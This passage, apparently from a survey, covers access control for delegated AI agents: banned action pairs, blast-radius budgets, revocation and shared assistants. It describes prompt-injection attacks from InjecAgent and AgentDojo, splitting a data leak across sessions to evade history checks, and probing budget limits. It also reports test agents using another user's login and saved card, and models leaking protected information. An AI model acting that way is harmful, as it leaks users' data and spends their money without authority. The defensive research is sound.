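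*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes an Agentic Principal Chain to catch permitted actions whose combined effect exceeds a limit. The chain is a record of the authority and past actions of every agent working on one task session. A gateway outside the language models holds the record, narrows the authority at each delegation, and checks every action before it happens.

Each agent in the chain has a scope S = (R, A, D, X). R is the set of resources it may use, A the types of action it may take, D the classes of data it may handle, and X the pairs of action types that must not both occur in the session. When an agent passes work on, the gateway combines its scope with the one set for the new agent's role:

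S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The new agent gets only the permissions that appear in both scopes, but all the prohibitions that appear in either. For Mara's hotel booking, the result might be:

| | Assistant | Role of a hotel agent | Resulting scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Calendar, bank account, marketplace | Bank account, marketplace, room inventory | Bank account, marketplace |
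| A | Read private data, search, pay, send externally | Search, pay, send externally, edit account details | Search, pay, send externally |
| D | Public, private | Public | Public |
| X | Read private data + send externally | Edit account details + pay | Both pairs |

The first banned pair applies to the hotel agent even though that agent can't read private data. The session has one shared history, so if the assistant has already read Mara's calendar, the gateway blocks the hotel agent from sending external messages.

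That would also block an honest message to the hotel about a late arrival. Muruaga allows exceptions for pairs of actions that the declared task explicitly authorises, if someone sets them before the session starts. Mara's trip needs both actions, so her assistant would probably need this exception, and the rule would then no longer protect her calendar. The design also supports bans on ordered sequences, which allow no such exceptions.

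### Inherited budgets and the two theorems

The session also has six budget ceilings, which cover delegation depth, irreversible actions, data sensitivity, activity across different domains, computing cost and "blast radius", an estimate of the damage an agent could do. Each resource gets a blast score from 0 to 1, based on how many people or systems it affects, how hard the damage is to reverse and how sensitive the data is. In one example, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40 and an external email 0.78.

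An agent p can reach only the resources in its scope whose score fits within its remaining budget:

BR(p) = {r in R(p) : blast(r) ≤ ceiling(p) − used(p)}

The first theorem is that delegation never increases the blast radius, or BR(child) ⊆ BR(parent). Narrowing ensures that the child's resources are a subset of the parent's. The child's ceiling is no higher than the parent's, and the child inherits the parent's usage, so it has no more budget left than the parent. The parent can therefore reach any resource the child can, and the same argument applies at every later step.

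Suppose the assistant has a ceiling of 0.90 and has used 0.10. It has 0.80 left, which is enough to send an external email. If each delegation multiplies the ceiling by 0.7, Muruaga's default, the hotel agent's ceiling is 0.63. The 0.10 already used also counts against the hotel agent, so it has 0.53 left and can reach the team document but can't send the email.

The theorem compares each agent only with the one above it. If the flight agent also had 0.53 left, the two could use 1.06 between them, which is more than the assistant's 0.80. As in the €1,100 problem, the solution is a single counter for the whole session. If the assistant keeps using its budget after delegating, the gateway must add that usage to the hotel agent's total too, or the hotel agent could end up with more budget than the assistant.

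The second theorem applies when X contains, for each harmful outcome, at least one pair of action types that the outcome requires. In that case, no sequence of permitted actions can produce any of those outcomes. Such a sequence would have to include both actions of a banned pair, but the gateway would have refused the later one because the earlier one was already in the history.

This holds only if X is complete and doesn't change during the session, and if the gateway admits actions one at a time. If one agent asks to read a file while another asks to send an email, neither action is in the history yet, so a gateway that checks both requests at once may allow both. Besides the direct external email, X would also need to ban longer sequences, such as reading a confidential file, copying it into a new document and sending that document through an internal channel.

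### The six checks

Before each action, the gateway applies six checks, and the action must pass all of them.

| Check | What the gateway verifies | Example of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent has a verified place in the chain | An unknown agent asks to pay |
| Scope and history | The action fits the scope and the remaining budgets, and completes no banned combination | The assistant reads private data and then tries to send an external email |
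| Context | The request belongs to this task and this version of the policy | Someone reuses a request from Mara's last trip |
| Approval | A high-impact action has a single-use approval for exactly that action | The agent uses approval for one hotel to book another |
| Evidence | The gateway can write to a tamper-evident log | The log is offline |
| Intent | The action fits the task declared at the start | The hotel agent tries to delete a file |

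The theorems don't cover the approval and intent checks, which depend on how well someone has set the thresholds and described the task.

### Test results

Muruaga first used InjecAgent, a collection of 1,054 simulated attacks. The test assumes the agent attempts every attack, so the success rate without defences is 100%. It measures only whether the gateway would block each attempt.

| Attack | No defence | Full list of banned pairs | One pair missing |
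|---|---|---|---|
| Data stealing (544 cases) | 100% | 0% | 39.9% |
| Direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% | 82.0% |

Two in five of the data-stealing attacks got through because one pair was missing from the list, so the guarantee depends on the list being complete. Most direct-harm attacks still succeeded because they needed only one action, which was within the agent's scope. For example, the chain checks only the type of action, so the bank has to check the payee's name to stop a payment to the wrong person.

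The labels on tools have to be accurate too. On another benchmark, 60 of 200 "stealthy" attacks got through because two tools that export data were labeled in the test as tools that only write it. Muruaga reports that the existing rules would have blocked both tools if they had been labeled correctly.

The live tests used AgentDojo, where Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker controlled the model. The success rate of attempts to leak data fell from 75–100%, depending on the domain, to 0% in all four domains. The rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attempts to manipulate records or bookings. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used the same type of action as the user's own task, such as creating a calendar event.

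Agents also completed less legitimate work. Across 949 combinations of task and attack, their completion rate fell 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval and 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions.

Muruaga also tested hand-written policies in Progent, which checks each tool call separately. Progent also blocked every attack in the domains where both systems ran, and agents completed about as much work with either system in the two domains compared. The AgentDojo results therefore don't show that rules about combinations are necessary when someone has written good rules for single calls. Rules about combinations matter more when an agent needs both permissions and no sensible limit on either one would prevent the leak.

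### Other ways to use history

The chain records types of action but not which data went where, so it bans an external message after a private read even if the message contains nothing private. It also bans a private read after an external message, so an assistant that has written to a hotel can't read private data later in the session.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) attaches labels to the data instead. In its example, an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside website, copies a confidential inventory over the report file, and then tries to upload the file again with the same command. Tether allows the first upload but refuses the second because the file now carries the inventory's label. The label follows the data through any number of intermediate files, and the agent can still upload unrelated public files.

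Tether tracks where data goes by running each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holding back its network requests and recording which files it reads and writes. It then commits or discards the results. Because a program's reads and writes don't reveal exactly which data it copied, Tether treats anything written after a confidential read as possibly confidential. On two sets of programming tasks, it blocked every attack whose actions it could trace, and it wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. These results exclude background programs and databases, which Tether can't follow in detail, and attacks that break no data-flow rule, such as sabotaging code that the agent is allowed to edit.

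Labels become less useful when data passes through a language model. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that a model's output must currently carry the labels of all its inputs. If Mara's assistant reads one private appointment, every message it writes afterwards counts as private. This buildup is called label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which the amount of useful work lost to label creep depended strongly on how agents were connected and which tools each one had. Giving the calendar and the outgoing mail to separate agents might therefore preserve more useful work.

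Another group of systems applies rules to the order of events. Dogwood, a policy language from Amazon Web Services, lets a rule refer to an agent's earlier tool calls, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). A company could use it to require a manager's approval at some point before a payment. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies similar rules while the model is still writing the tool call, which makes it possible to steer the model to a permitted call. Such rules are better suited to enforcing procedures than to preventing leaks. Sistla and colleagues note that a system without labels on files must reconstruct the data's path from past events, and can do so only over a fixed number of steps.

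All of these methods need a complete history of actions. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) treats trustworthy records as a prerequisite, since a rule about an earlier action can't be enforced if nobody logged that action.

### Splitting the work across sessions

An attacker can also evade the history check by splitting an attack across sessions, because the Agentic Principal Chain starts each session with an empty record. An agent could read a confidential file on Monday, save a summary in its notes and email the notes on Tuesday. Neither session contains both a confidential read and an external email, so the gateway allows every step. Muruaga confirmed in a test that this attack works and lists it as a known limitation. In *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026), attacks through saved files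 succeeded in 64.7% of runs.

One remedy is to keep an agent's history when the session or the grant changes. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes a single record of admitted actions that carries over to new grants and covers every interface an agent uses. An agent then can't clear its record by switching from a programming interface to a browser.

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system that keeps a permanent log of which private facts an agent has disclosed to whom. Suppose Mara's assistant gives the airline her passport number at check-in and later, in a separate task, emails the airline's confirmation to a friend. GAAP treats the confirmation as if it may contain anything she has told the airline, so it asks her whether the friend may have the passport number. Trusted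 descriptions of each service can reduce the number of these questions, for example by stating that an airline never sends back a password. In tests, GAAP blocked every disclosure attack but lowered task completion by up to 10%.

If a permanent history means that one confidential read bans an agent from sending external email forever, the agent soon becomes useless. But if the ban expires after a week, an attacker can wait until it ends. Labeling the data avoids part of this problem, because the restriction then applies to the confidential data and not to everything the agent does afterwards.

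### When organisations share no history

Muruaga's design assumes that every action passes through one gateway, but no company runs such a gateway for Mara's whole trip. Suppose the assistant reads her calendar and the marketplace's hotel agent then sends a hotel some of her free times. The calendar service logs a permitted read and the marketplace logs a permitted message, so neither company has any reason to suspect a leak.

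Comparing organisations' records in pairs doesn't always help. If three companies each held €400 of Mara's budget, any two would total €800 and appear safe, but all three would total €1,200. Heng proves that for some sets of rules, checking groups of any fixed size can miss a conflict that appears only when everyone's records are combined.

The easiest solution is to use an organisation that all the relevant actions already pass through. For the €900 limit, that is Mara's bank, which can run the counter without help from the airline or the marketplace as long as every grant derived from her approval carries the same identifier. No single organisation handles every action involving her calendar.

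A company could also send the relevant history with its request. The hotel agent's token might include a signed note that the assistant has read private data, and the marketplace could then refuse to send external messages. However, the note would cover only what happened before the assistant's company signed it, and a dishonest company could leave it out. The note also wouldn't cover the flight agent, which is on a separate branch of the errand.

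The third option is to divide the rule in advance, as with the budget. The assistant may read the calendar, but software lets it pass only the trip dates and the price limit to the hotel agent. The hotel agent can then be allowed to send messages, because it never receives anything private to put in them. Each company can enforce its own half of the rule without knowing the other's history. Like the €500/€400 split, this is safe but inflexible. If a meeting called for a late checkout, the hotel agent wouldn't know to ask for one.

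### What shared counters and records reveal

A counter can leak information even if it only returns yes or no. Suppose the hotel agent asks to reserve €600 and the bank refuses, then asks for €550 and the bank accepts. The marketplace now knows roughly how much Mara has left. If it also knows her €900 total, which some token designs reveal to every agent in the chain, it can work out that her flight cost about €350 and offer her a €550 room. Muruaga's threat model includes attackers who probe limits this way. The bank could make probing harder by limiting failed requests, although an honest agent may also need several attempts.

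Fixed shares reveal less, because the bank's answer to the hotel agent doesn't depend on the price of the flight. Mara might accept the lost flexibility for that reason.

Full records expose much more than a counter does, because a shared history of Mara's errands would reveal as much about her life as a central log. Zhu and Wang say explicitly that their design doesn't conceal accounting data. GAAP avoids sharing by keeping its log where the agent software runs, often on the user's own computer. The companies then learn nothing about one another from the log, but a thief who copied it would have a list of who holds which of Mara's private details. Because GAAP records only what her own agent sends, the log wouldn't show whether the marketplace had passed those details on to anyone else.

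## How is a grant withdrawn after it has been passed on?

Suppose the meeting Mara is travelling for is cancelled, and she withdraws the assistant's grant at noon on 10 December. By then the assistant has passed part of it to the flight agent, which has passed a smaller part to the booking agent. Mara wants all three to stop, though she may not know that the booking agent exists.

### Four ways for authority to end

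| | What ends | Who has to act | Can it resume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | A grant or token, at a time fixed in advance | Nobody | Only with a new grant |
| Revocation | A grant or token, before it expires | Mara, or someone entitled to act for her | Only with a new grant |
| Suspension | The use of a grant or an identity, for the time being | Mara, or the agent's operator | Yes |
| Retirement | The agent's identity | The agent's operator | No |

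Revoking Mara's grant shouldn't affect the assistant's other customers, but retiring the assistant's identity stops its work for everyone. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping a retired agent's record, because deleting it would leave log entries that nobody could trace to an agent. They also list more reasons to revoke an agent's authority than an employer would have to revoke an employee's, including a change of model or prompt, a corrupted memory and a detected prompt injection.

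Suspension is useful while nobody knows what has gone wrong. When an IETF working group discussed which statuses a credential could have, one participant gave a lost phone as an example of when suspension would help. Others preferred to define only "OK" and "revoked", since many companies find suspension too complex to use.

### Why the booking agent may keep working

The booking agent has its own token, signed by the flight agent and valid until noon on 15 December. Mara's withdrawal changes a record at the authorization server but doesn't change that token. If the flight agent made the token offline, the server has no record of the booking agent. A bank that checks the chain offline still finds valid signatures and limits, so the booking agent could buy a ticket almost five days after Mara cancelled. South calls revocation along such chains "largely unsolved".

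Sweeney (2026) points out in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* that the Token Exchange standard leaves revocation to whoever implements it. So even if a server issues every token online and has a record of the booking agent's token, it may not cancel that token along with the assistant's.

The bank can close this gap by checking the status of every token in the chain, as *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests. The booking agent has to present the assistant's token along with its own, so the bank can refuse the payment if Mara has revoked the assistant's token, but the bank still needs a way to learn of the revocation.

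### How much an agent can do in the meantime

A grant can last for weeks while each token issued under it lasts for minutes, provided that agents have to renew their tokens. The server refuses to renew after a withdrawal, so an agent can continue only until its current token runs out. The worst case is that Mara withdraws just after a renewal:

actions after withdrawal ≤ calls per minute × token lifetime in minutes

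An agent that makes six calls a minute with a 15-minute token can make up to 90 more calls after its grant is withdrawn. If the token instead allows ten calls, the agent can make at most ten more, however fast it works. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) derives both limits and calculates that renewing a token good for *n* calls adds one request for every *n* calls.

| Token valid for | Further actions at 6 calls a minute | Further actions at 60 calls a minute | Renewals at 6 calls a minute |
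|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90 | 900 | One per 90 calls (1.1%) |
| 5 minutes | 30 | 300 | One per 30 calls (3.3%) |
| 1 minute | 6 | 60 | One per 6 calls (16.7%) |
| 50 calls | 50 | 50 | One per 50 calls (2%) |
| 10 calls | 10 | 10 | One per 10 calls (10%) |

When an agent works at a steady, known speed, a time limit and a call limit have the same effect, because tightening either one reduces exposure but requires more renewals. They differ when an agent speeds up, as a compromised one might. In Parakhin's simulation of a very fast agent, a token with a time limit allowed 6,000 unauthorized actions, while a cap of 50 calls allowed 50. But in a simulated chain of slow payment agents, a cap of 60 calls allowed an average of 32 unauthorized actions, about the same as a time limit (30) and twice as many as sending out a revocation immediately (15).

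A call limit alone also works poorly for an agent that acts rarely. If the booking agent made one call a day, a ten-call token would stay valid for ten days. Adding a time limit avoids this. Sweeney's draft recommends a 15-minute lifetime and gives an example with a cap of ten calls. The cap applies to each token, so limiting several agents together requires a shared counter, as with the €900.

Ten calls can also do a lot of harm if each one is a payment. The envelope's limit of one flight and one room protects Mara's money more than the token's lifetime does. The exposure calculation is more useful for actions she allowed without a limit, such as searches.

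### Telling the services

Mara's bank can learn of a withdrawal sooner than the token's expiry in several ways.

The service that accepts a token can check with the issuer at every use that the token is still valid. A withdrawal then takes effect almost at once, but each payment has to wait for the issuer's answer.

The issuer can instead publish a status list, which marks each token as valid or revoked. The bank periodically downloads the whole list and looks up the token in its own copy, so the issuer doesn't learn which token the bank checked. If the bank downloads the list every ten minutes, it may take up to ten minutes to learn of a withdrawal.

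With shared security signals, the issuer notifies the organisations that need to know about a withdrawal. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines how to push these messages to recipients or let recipients collect them. The issuer has to know whom to notify, which is difficult when agents have passed the grant on offline.

Sweeney proposes a delegation server, a credential broker that also issues every new delegation. The server therefore has a complete list of the tokens descended from any given token. When Mara revokes a token, the server must cancel it within one second and all its descendants within five, and report how many it cancelled. These times are requirements in a draft, not measurements. Like other brokers, the server keeps many people's credentials in one place.

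| Method | Delay before a withdrawal takes effect | If the service behind it is down | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived tokens | Up to the token's remaining life | Agents stop as their tokens run out | The issuer learns which agents are still active |
| Check at every use | Almost none | No check can finish | The issuer learns of every use |
| Status list | Until the next download | The last copy still works but gets older | The issuer learns little about individual uses |
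| Shared signals | Usually short, but unlimited if a message gets lost | News of withdrawals stops, perhaps unnoticed | Recipients learn that Mara withdrew a grant |
| Delegation server | One to five seconds, if it meets the draft's requirements | All work that depends on it stops | The server sees every action |

Short-lived tokens combine well with any of the others, because they limit the damage if the news doesn't arrive.

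### Signals that arrive and have no effect

An issuer can receive confirmation that a revocation signal arrived even though nothing has changed at the point where an agent acts. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested this on 16 cloud machines in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*. Two receivers each passed revocation signals to four gateways, and each gateway controlled access to a set of tools. The researchers then blocked the path from one receiver to its gateways.

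Both receivers acknowledged and stored the revocation, so the sender had good reason to think it had worked, but the four cut-off gateways kept accepting calls. In each of 30 rounds, 112 of the 225 calls made after the revocation still took effect, and a second run on separate machines gave the same result. The share of calls that took effect depends on how many the experimenters sent through those gateways, so it doesn't indicate how often such failures happen in practice.

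A test with a live agent had a similar outcome. When the revocation reached the gateways, they blocked all 31 of the agent's later calls. When the revocation stopped at the receivers, the agent made 344 further calls and changed files or database records 145 times.

Adding a second delivery route didn't always help. A receiver could learn of a revocation by collecting its own messages, but not if someone had already acknowledged the message, because the sender then no longer held it. It would be safer for Mara's bank to confirm a withdrawal only after each of its payment systems has reported that it now refuses the grant, and then to check for a while that no payment gets through. This would still cover only the systems the bank knows about.

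### Removing one link

Mara may want to withdraw only some of the authority she has granted. Suppose the flight agent and the hotel agent have both authorized the same search agent to look up travel options for her. She decides to take the train and cancels the flight agent's grant, but the search agent should keep working because she still needs a hotel.

A simple rule, which cancels the withdrawn grant and everything below it, would stop the search agent. A rule that cancels only what one company can see has the opposite fault, because it misses helpers that belong to other companies. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the right set of agents to stop as

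reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here G is the network of grants, e is the withdrawn link, and "reach" means all the agents connected to a trusted starting point such as Mara. The formula gives the agents that had a valid path before the withdrawal and have none after it. The search agent still has a path through the hotel agent, so it isn't among them.

When several links are withdrawn in one batch, VERA removes all of them before it looks for surviving paths. If Mara cancels the flight and hotel agents' links to the search agent at the same time, software that checks each link separately will find that the other link still supports the search agent, and will leave it active. In a test on random networks, this mistake left at least one agent wrongly active in about 21% of such batches.

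In tests on real agent software running prepared tasks, VERA correctly kept a shared agent working in all 320 withdrawals where the agent had another valid path, while the simple rule stopped it every time. Each link carries a signature, so a bank can check the result without asking a central service. But the bank has to see about two thirds of the record of who authorized whom, which is a lot to disclose when it may only need to know about one agent.

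VERA determines who should lose authority, but the methods above are still needed to communicate the withdrawal. It also assumes that one valid path is enough to authorize an action. That assumption would fail if an action needed approval from both Mara and her employer, because losing either approval would have to stop it.

An agent that keeps running under another grant must stop relying on the one it lost. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) requires the agent to switch explicitly to a grant that is still valid. Otherwise, the search agent could finish work for the cancelled flight by using its permission to look for hotels.

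### When the revocation service is unreachable

Suppose the booking agent asks to pay €420 and the bank can't reach the service that confirms whether Mara's grant is still valid. If the bank refuses the payment, she may miss the fare even though she never withdrew the grant, but if it allows the payment and she has withdrawn the grant, the agent spends her money without permission. More frequent updates don't help while the connection is down, because no protocol can deliver them to the bank.

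If the bank refuses requests when it can't reach the revocation service, an attacker can stop everyone's errands by taking the service down. If the bank allows them, an attacker can block the bank's connection to the service and keep using a stolen grant after it has been revoked.

Withdrawals are presumably much rarer than ordinary payments, so a rule that always refuses will mostly block people who have withdrawn nothing. The rule may still be right, because wrongly refusing a payment and wrongly allowing one can do very different amounts of harm. Liu, Yu and Zhang decline to recommend one rule for every case, and suggest that high-impact work might pause until the enforcement points confirm the change. For example, the bank could accept an hour-old status list for a balance check but require one less than a minute old for a payment. It could also reserve the €420 and complete the payment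 once the connection returns, if the airline will hold the fare.

Short-lived tokens limit how long a withdrawn grant can still be used during an outage. If tokens last 15 minutes, the bank accepts unexpired ones, and agents can't renew them, the risk ends within 15 minutes, but all work stops then too. A longer token lifetime lets legitimate work continue through a longer outage, but it also extends the risk.

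### Grants that outlive their purpose

All of this assumes that somebody withdraws the grant. *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) is concerned with tokens that stay valid after their task has lapsed. For example, a finance chief's research agent may still be gathering confidential figures for a presentation five minutes after the board has approved it. Nobody needs the work any more, but no check fails because the token is valid and each request is within the agent's permissions.

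The draft's remedy is a Mission, a lasting record of the task a person approved and the authority it requires. It works like this:

1. The agent describes the task, and the authorization server works out which permissions it needs.
2. The user approves them, and the server records the Mission as active.
3. Every token for the task carries the Mission's identifier.
4. Before it issues or renews a token, the server checks that the Mission is still active.
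5. When someone revokes the Mission or its time runs out, the server issues no more tokens for it.

Mara could revoke a Mission without knowing which tokens exist or who holds them. A service will still accept tokens already issued until they expire, unless it checks with the issuer. In the basic design, a Mission can be active, revoked or expired. A companion draft covers suspension and completion. Software must treat a Mission as inactive if it doesn't recognise the Mission's state. Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Mission*, proposes a similar record, and a separate authority evaluates every later authorization request against it.

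Neither record changes by itself when the purpose ends. A person or another system has to report that the board has approved the presentation. An expiry time can stand in for this event, but it is only a guess about when the work will be finished.

Part of Mara's errand is easier to check, because it is complete once she has one flight and one room, and the bank can count those. The cancelled meeting is harder to detect, because her assistant sees only that she is now free on 10 March, which could have many explanations. It could ask her whether the trip is still on, which seems better than letting it read her meeting titles.

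### Actions already under way

Withdrawing a grant stops future requests, but some actions may already be out of the agent's control. Zhou and Zhang argue that what revocation can prevent depends on how far an action has progressed.

| When Mara withdraws the grant | What the withdrawal can still do |
|---|---|
| The booking agent is comparing fares | Prevent the purchase |
| The purchase is waiting in the airline's queue | Prevent it only if the airline cancels it or checks the grant again |
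| The bank has sent a payment and had no reply | Block a second attempt, but not show whether the first succeeded |
| The airline has issued the ticket | Nothing |
| The marketplace has received Mara's travel dates | Nothing about what it already knows |

Cancelling a task doesn't reliably stop actions that are already queued. Zhu and Wang note that MCP and A2A treat cancellation as a request, which a service may acknowledge while continuing the work. Shutting down the agent also doesn't cancel an order that an airline has already accepted.

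One protocol first marks the grant as withdrawn, so that nobody can create new authority from it. Each service then sets up a fence, a point after which it refuses any action that depends on the old grant, including actions already in its queue. The service also signs an account of what it accepted earlier and any work it handed to another service. A coordinator compares these accounts, because an order could be in transit between two companies even when both their queues look empty.

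After a withdrawal, the grant may have no remaining effects, some work may still be live, or it may be impossible to tell which. If a service can't report what it has accepted, the coordinator can't tell, however long it waits. In simulated tests, a previously scheduled action still went through when the researchers only cancelled the task or only withdrew the grant, but the fence stopped it. No real airline or bank took part, and the method depends on every service involved agreeing to build a fence.

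Actions already taken under the grant require compensation, which means new actions that make up for the old ones. Compensation may be incomplete. If the ticket cost €420 and the airline refunds €350, Mara is still €70 short. Compensation also needs its own authority. When Mara withdrew the whole grant, the assistant lost the power to cancel the hotel room it had booked for her. Her envelope already required her new approval for any change to a booking, so she could give the assistant a new grant that covers only cancellations and refunds.

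A refund can't compensate for a disclosure. Parakhin observes that an agent that has read 50 records still has their contents in its context after it loses access to the records. Mara can ask the marketplace to delete her travel dates, but she can't check that it has.

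## How can agents act for several people at once?

So far, the agents have used only Mara's authority, and only she could withdraw it. Suppose her colleague Jon joins the trip. They could share one assistant, or each could have their own and let the assistants negotiate dates and hotels. Some actions, such as a payment from their team's budget, might also need approval from both of them. The main risk of sharing an assistant is exposing private information. Negotiation can create conflicts of interest, and joint actions need a way to count approvals.

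### One assistant in a shared channel

South describes a finance chief who has an agent answer questions in a company chat channel. The agent has the finance chief's permissions, which include access to salary data, but some people in the channel are not allowed to see salaries. If one of them asks about pay, the agent can look up the figures and post them for everyone. OAuth's designers had in mind software that acts for one person, and South says no popular protocol supports agents shared by a group.

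Mara and Jon would have the same problem. Both may read the budget and the itinerary. Mara may also read the salary file, and Jon may also read the client notes. Their assistant could follow any of three rules.

| Rule | Files it may use when Mara asks | Files it may use when Jon asks | Who is harmed or hindered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection: files both may read | Budget, itinerary | Budget, itinerary | Mara can't get help with salaries, nor Jon with client notes |
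| Union: files either may read | All four | All four | Jon can learn colleagues' salaries, and Mara can learn clients' confidences |
| The requester's own rights | Budget, itinerary, salaries | Budget, itinerary, client notes | Nobody in a private chat, but in a shared channel each sees the other's answers |

The union is the worst of these, because it lets each person read files through the assistant that they couldn't open themselves. The requester's own rights work well until somebody else can see the answer. It therefore makes sense to base the rule on the audience:

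files allowed = the files that every person who will see the answer may read

In a private chat with Mara, this gives the assistant all three of her files. In the channel, it gives the intersection.

*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, argues for this rule and for having software apply it before any content reaches the model. Checking the finished answer is less reliable because it can contain what the model has read in a disguised form. In one of the paper's examples, a reply that proposes meeting on 7 May reveals a project's revenue of $7 million. The paper allows an exception if the information's owner explicitly consents to share it.

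The audience rule becomes more restrictive as a group grows. If an intern who may read only the itinerary joins the channel, the assistant can no longer discuss the budget there with anyone. If a hotel manager from outside the company joins, the assistant may be unable to use any internal files there.

The same principle applies to models that a company trains on its own documents, since a model can repeat or paraphrase its training data. Bhatt and colleagues would let people use such a model only if they may read every document in the training set. A model trained on the budget and the itinerary could serve both Mara and Jon, but adding the salary file would exclude Jon. Finding the combination of people and documents with the widest coverage is computationally hard. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning uses a shortcut based on groups that already appear in documents' access lists. For each group,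 it finds the documents that all its members may read, then adds anyone else who may read all of them.

Other people in a channel also can't easily tell who authorized a message. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes a group chat in which a personal agent replied and the others couldn't tell whether its owner had requested the reply, had given it a standing instruction or had nothing to do with it. If Mara's assistant writes "we can spend €900" in the channel, Jon needs to know whether she approved that.

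### What the assistant remembers

Checking access to files doesn't protect what an assistant has already learned from them. Suppose Mara privately asks the assistant to work out the trip's staff costs from the salary file, and it saves a note of the daily rate of Jon's manager. A week later, Jon asks in the channel why the budget is so tight. The assistant finds its note and quotes the rate without opening the salary file. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a research group's agent saves one member's laboratory methods and later reveals that person's unpublished work to a colleague.

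Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, applies the audience rule to memory. The assistant labels each item with the people who were present when it recorded the item, and may use the item later only if

V ⊆ A

Here V is the set of people who can see the current conversation, and A is the original audience. The audience for the note about the daily rate is {Mara}, but the channel's viewers are {Mara, Jon}, so the software leaves the note out before it calls the model. The audience for a note recorded in the channel includes both people, so the assistant can also use it in a private chat with either of them. If the software can't determine who is present, it allows only public items.

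No forbidden item reached the model in 79 synthetic scenarios. Liu points out that the rule itself guarantees this result, which doesn't show how a model behaves. The rule also blocks some harmless uses. If Mara tells Jon and their manager the same news in separate chats, the assistant can't mention it when all three are together, because neither item's audience includes all three.

Since the label records who was present, it doesn't change if Jon later loses access to the budget file. A note about the budget would still be available to him unless the software also checked his current permissions. Liu's design also assumes that the assistant has one owner who can see everything it remembers, but a team's assistant may have no such person.

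### Using someone else's login

Shared memory can also lead an agent to act in the wrong person's account. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 763 past logins from 99 simulated users into one store. For 84.7% of the apps that tasks required, a search of the store returned another user's login. But the agents rarely used these logins. With ordinary notes, an agent running a DeepSeek model did not use another person's access in any of 60 runs.

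The risk was much higher when the user's own login was missing and the memory listed someone else's login as the user's. In this stress test, each of seven models used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15 runs. Some of these runs passed the benchmark's check for success. In one, the agent bought the right earbuds with another user's saved card.

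Naming each login's owner in otherwise identical notes reduced this misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. However, when the memory contained only correct logins, adding the names led each model to complete three to five fewer tasks successfully. A wrong name brought much of the misuse back, so the name should come from a verified sign-in, not from the model's guess.

Names are a second layer of protection behind access control, in the view of So and colleagues. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports three measures that each stopped one user's entries from reaching another in synthetic tests: separate stores, a filter by owner, and an ownership check on the search results. Separate stores for logins seem the obvious choice for Mara and Jon, because neither needs the other's password to plan their trip.

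### When users give conflicting instructions

Suppose Mara tells the shared assistant to book a morning flight and Jon tells it to book an evening one. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 26 models on problems like this with simulated users. In the first scenario, users with different levels of authority gave sometimes conflicting instructions, and the model had to decide which to follow and carry them out. In the second, it had to protect information that only some users could have, while others lied about their authority or pressed it to disclose. In the third, it had to arrange meetings. Four of the stronger models scored as follows, out of 100.

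| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Withholding from unauthorized users | Serving authorized users | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol withheld secrets almost perfectly, but it often failed to help people who were entitled to an answer. Protection also weakened during long conversations. Claude Sonnet 5's score for withholding information fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, so a short test can make a shared assistant look safer than it is.

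Yang and colleagues then reran some cases with four models to isolate the effect of having several users. When one organizer spoke for everyone and the participants' constraints stayed the same, the models' success rate at arranging meetings rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from keeping track of separate people. The effect on secrecy was less consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked less protected information to a lone attacker than in a group, but GPT-5.2 leaked none in a group and some in about a third of its conversations with a lone attacker.

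The test simplifies authority by ranking users. Mara might decide her own departure time even if Jon is more senior, while their manager decides the budget. Yang and colleagues say that authority in real use should come from explicit rules about ownership, delegation and consent. Job titles are a poor substitute for such rules, as one of their controls shows. When the instructions gave the highest authority to people with junior titles, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points.

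Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, move these decisions out of the model. Their system works in four steps:

1. Ordinary software looks up which protected items each user may receive.
2. A second component settles conflicting instructions by authority.
3. A separate model session writes each person's reply, without the other users' conversations.
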